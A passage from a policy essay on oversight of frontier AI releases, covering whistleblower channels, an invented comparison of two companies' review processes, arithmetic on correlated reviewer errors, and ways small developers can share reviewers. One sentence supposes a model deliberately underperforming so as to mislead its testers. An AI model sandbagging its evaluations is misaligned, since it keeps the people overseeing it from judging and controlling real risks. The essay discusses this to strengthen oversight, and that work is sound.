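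The companies are much better at inviting reports than at showing what happens to them. None of the nine companies in the index earned any points for measuring how well its system works, for instance by tracking how many reports are anonymous or how often whistleblowers suffer retaliation. None promised to monitor for retaliation for a year after an investigation. This is a serious gap, because a manager who wants to punish a whistleblower can wait until the next performance review.

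Meta's case shows that a reasonable policy score can be a poor guide to whether employees will speak up. Meta won an emergency arbitration ruling that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, from promoting her memoir. She faces fines of $50,000 for each breach of a non-disparagement agreement. The memoir is about her time at Facebook, not frontier AI, and Meta may be within its rights. But an engineer at Meta who is deciding whether to speak up will probably give the case more weight than the policy's wording.

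California's SB 53 already requires large developers to offer an anonymous channel, which means many companies will have one even if they reject the other nine elements. They can make it more credible by publishing each year how many reports they received, how many they upheld and what they changed.

### An invented release at two companies

In this invented example, two AI companies, Alder and Birch, have built the same model and plan to release it on day 30. Alder's chief executive appoints its advisory committee of respected researchers. Birch has adopted all ten elements.

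| Day | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Biology tests put the model just below the threshold. A tester notes that it ran without the search tool customers will have. | The same. |
| 2 | The model team starts a summary for the committee and leaves out the note as a minor detail. | The score is close enough to the threshold to start a review. The panel receives every test record, including the note. |
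| 6 | The committee isn't due to meet until day 24. | The panel's staff interview the tester and ask for new tests with search. |
| 13 | The marketing team briefs journalists. | With search, the model is over the threshold. The panel objects to the release. |
| 16 | The model team finishes its summary. | The chief executive asks the board to lift the objection because a rival is about to launch. The board declines. |
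| 24 | Two of the five committee members want more tests. The chief executive thanks them and decides to go ahead. | Engineers finish stronger filters, and outside biologists start testing them. |
| 30 | Alder releases the model. | Birch misses its launch date. |
| 41 | An outside researcher shows that the model, with search, gives useful help with a weapon. | The biologists confirm that the filters work. The panel closes its finding, and Birch releases the model. |
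| 48 | Alder adds similar filters, 18 days after release. | Internal auditors report on why the first tests left out search. |

The outcomes begin to differ on day 2, when Birch's panel gets the tester's note and Alder's committee doesn't. Alder's researchers may be as good as Birch's, but they have three weeks less to think about the model, and nothing in their summary would lead them to ask the right question. By the time they meet, the company has also promised journalists a launch.

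Without direct access, Birch's panel would have read the same summary as Alder's committee and probably approved the release. With access but no power to stop the release, it would have found the problem on day 13, but the chief executive could have launched anyway. The other elements of oversight matter less in this story because the tester wrote the note. If a manager had told the tester to delete it, the reporting channel might have been the only way for the panel to learn of it.

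An invented example can show how a process might work but not how often it would work. If the new tests had put the model below the threshold, Birch would have wasted a week of staff time, although it would still have launched on day 30. If the tester had not noticed the missing search tool, both companies might have released a dangerous model on the same day.

### Why the layers need separate sources

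Birch's panel and its outside biologists were useful partly because they looked at different evidence. Companies often count how many people reviewed a decision, but that number can be misleading if the reviewers all read the same report.

Suppose a company has three checks, such as a risk officer, a board committee and an outside reviewer, and each misses 20% of serious problems. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three miss a given problem is

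0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

Now suppose that all three rely on one report from the model team. In 10% of cases the report is so flawed that none of them can see the problem. In the other 90% they do as well as before. The chance that they all miss it is then

0.10 + (0.90 × 0.008) = 0.1072, or about 10.7%.

The shared report makes the company about thirteen times as likely to miss the problem. Adding a fourth reviewer who reads the same report barely helps, because the figure only falls to about 10.1%. Giving one of the original three their own access to the test records helps far more. If that reviewer still catches 80% of problems when the report is flawed, the chance of a miss becomes

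(0.10 × 0.2) + (0.90 × 0.008) = 0.0272, or about 2.7%.

A company with money for one more improvement should therefore usually spend it on a separate source of evidence before it hires another reader.

The percentages are made up, and real reviewers' mistakes are always somewhat related. People with the same training tend to overlook the same things. A model that deliberately underperforms could also mislead everyone who tests it, even if they work separately. In that case, reviewers could learn more from a different kind of evidence, such as records of how staff already use the model.

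### Delay, capture and paperwork

Companies worry that reviews will let competitors get ahead. Birch lost 11 days, about a tenth of the usual gap between major releases, and only because the panel found something. A review that starts with the first test results and finds nothing can often finish before the planned launch. Leading companies also seem able to bear some delay. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

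The objection is much stronger when a fix would take months and a less careful rival is close behind, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals didn't. But executives could make this argument about almost any release, so they shouldn't be the only people who judge it.

Anthropic sensibly requires both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to explicitly approve the risk report when a decision to go ahead gives "a major role" to the argument that the company's own models add little to the risk other developers already create. This gives the trust something close to a veto when competitive pressure is likely to be greatest. The rule's weakness is that management writes the report, and so has a lot of influence over how large a role the argument appears to play.

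Capture is harder to prevent than delay. Panel members who work with the same executives for years may come to see objections as disloyal, or may hold back because they want another term. A single fixed term of perhaps four years would remove the second motive. Publishing the number of objections each year would help outsiders notice a panel that never objects. Overseers can also be too cautious, because people will blame them for a disaster but seldom for delaying a useful model. The board's power to lift an objection partly protects against that.

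A company could also follow all ten clauses and produce little except documents. After the first year of its scaling policy, Anthropic reported that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late, and that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. An auditor who only checked for compliance would find the late evaluations first, because a missed date is easy to prove. The weak tests mattered much more because they could have made a dangerous model look safe, although Anthropic thought the risk of this was low.

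Anthropic dealt with the lateness partly by extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. That may well have been right, but a company can close almost any finding by relaxing the rule behind it, so the panel should have to approve such changes. The panel should also spend most of its time on a few questions, such as what evidence would change the decision-makers' minds, and leave checking dates to internal audit.

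### What a small developer could share or buy

A developer with 40 employees can't have a panel with its own laboratory staff, a risk officer and an audit team. It can still adopt much of the specification at little expense, because several elements are rules that don't require a department. It can name the decisions that need review, let reviewers read everything, record objections and keep a list of unfixed problems. It can also establish the power to stop a release, which adds no expense until someone uses it.

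The company could buy other elements from outside:

- An outside firm can run the anonymous hotline, as one does even for Anthropic. Reports should still go to a director who isn't an executive.
- Several developers could pay for a common pool of biologists and security experts, who would review a model when its test scores came near a threshold.
- An audit firm could provide internal audit for a few weeks a year, as one did for the bank Monzo when it was young.
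- The yearly outside check is external by definition, and developers could negotiate a standard price and scope together.

Sharing experts creates a problem of trust because the same person may review two competitors' models within weeks. In the 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues, only 59% of respondents agreed that AI companies should let researchers from rival companies examine their models before release. A neutral body should therefore employ the shared experts and bar them from working for any of the developers for some time afterwards.

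Separation is the hardest element for a small company to achieve. Everyone may own shares, and the person who objects to a launch may sit next to the person whose product it delays. The most practical solution is to appoint two or three outside directors, pay them a fixed fee and require their approval for the few releases that come near a threshold.

A company's size should affect how it arranges these elements more than whether it has them. A small team that trains a model capable of helping someone make a biological weapon needs the same scrutiny as a large one. Most small developers will never build such a model, and for them a written mandate, a hotline and an outside director to call may be enough.
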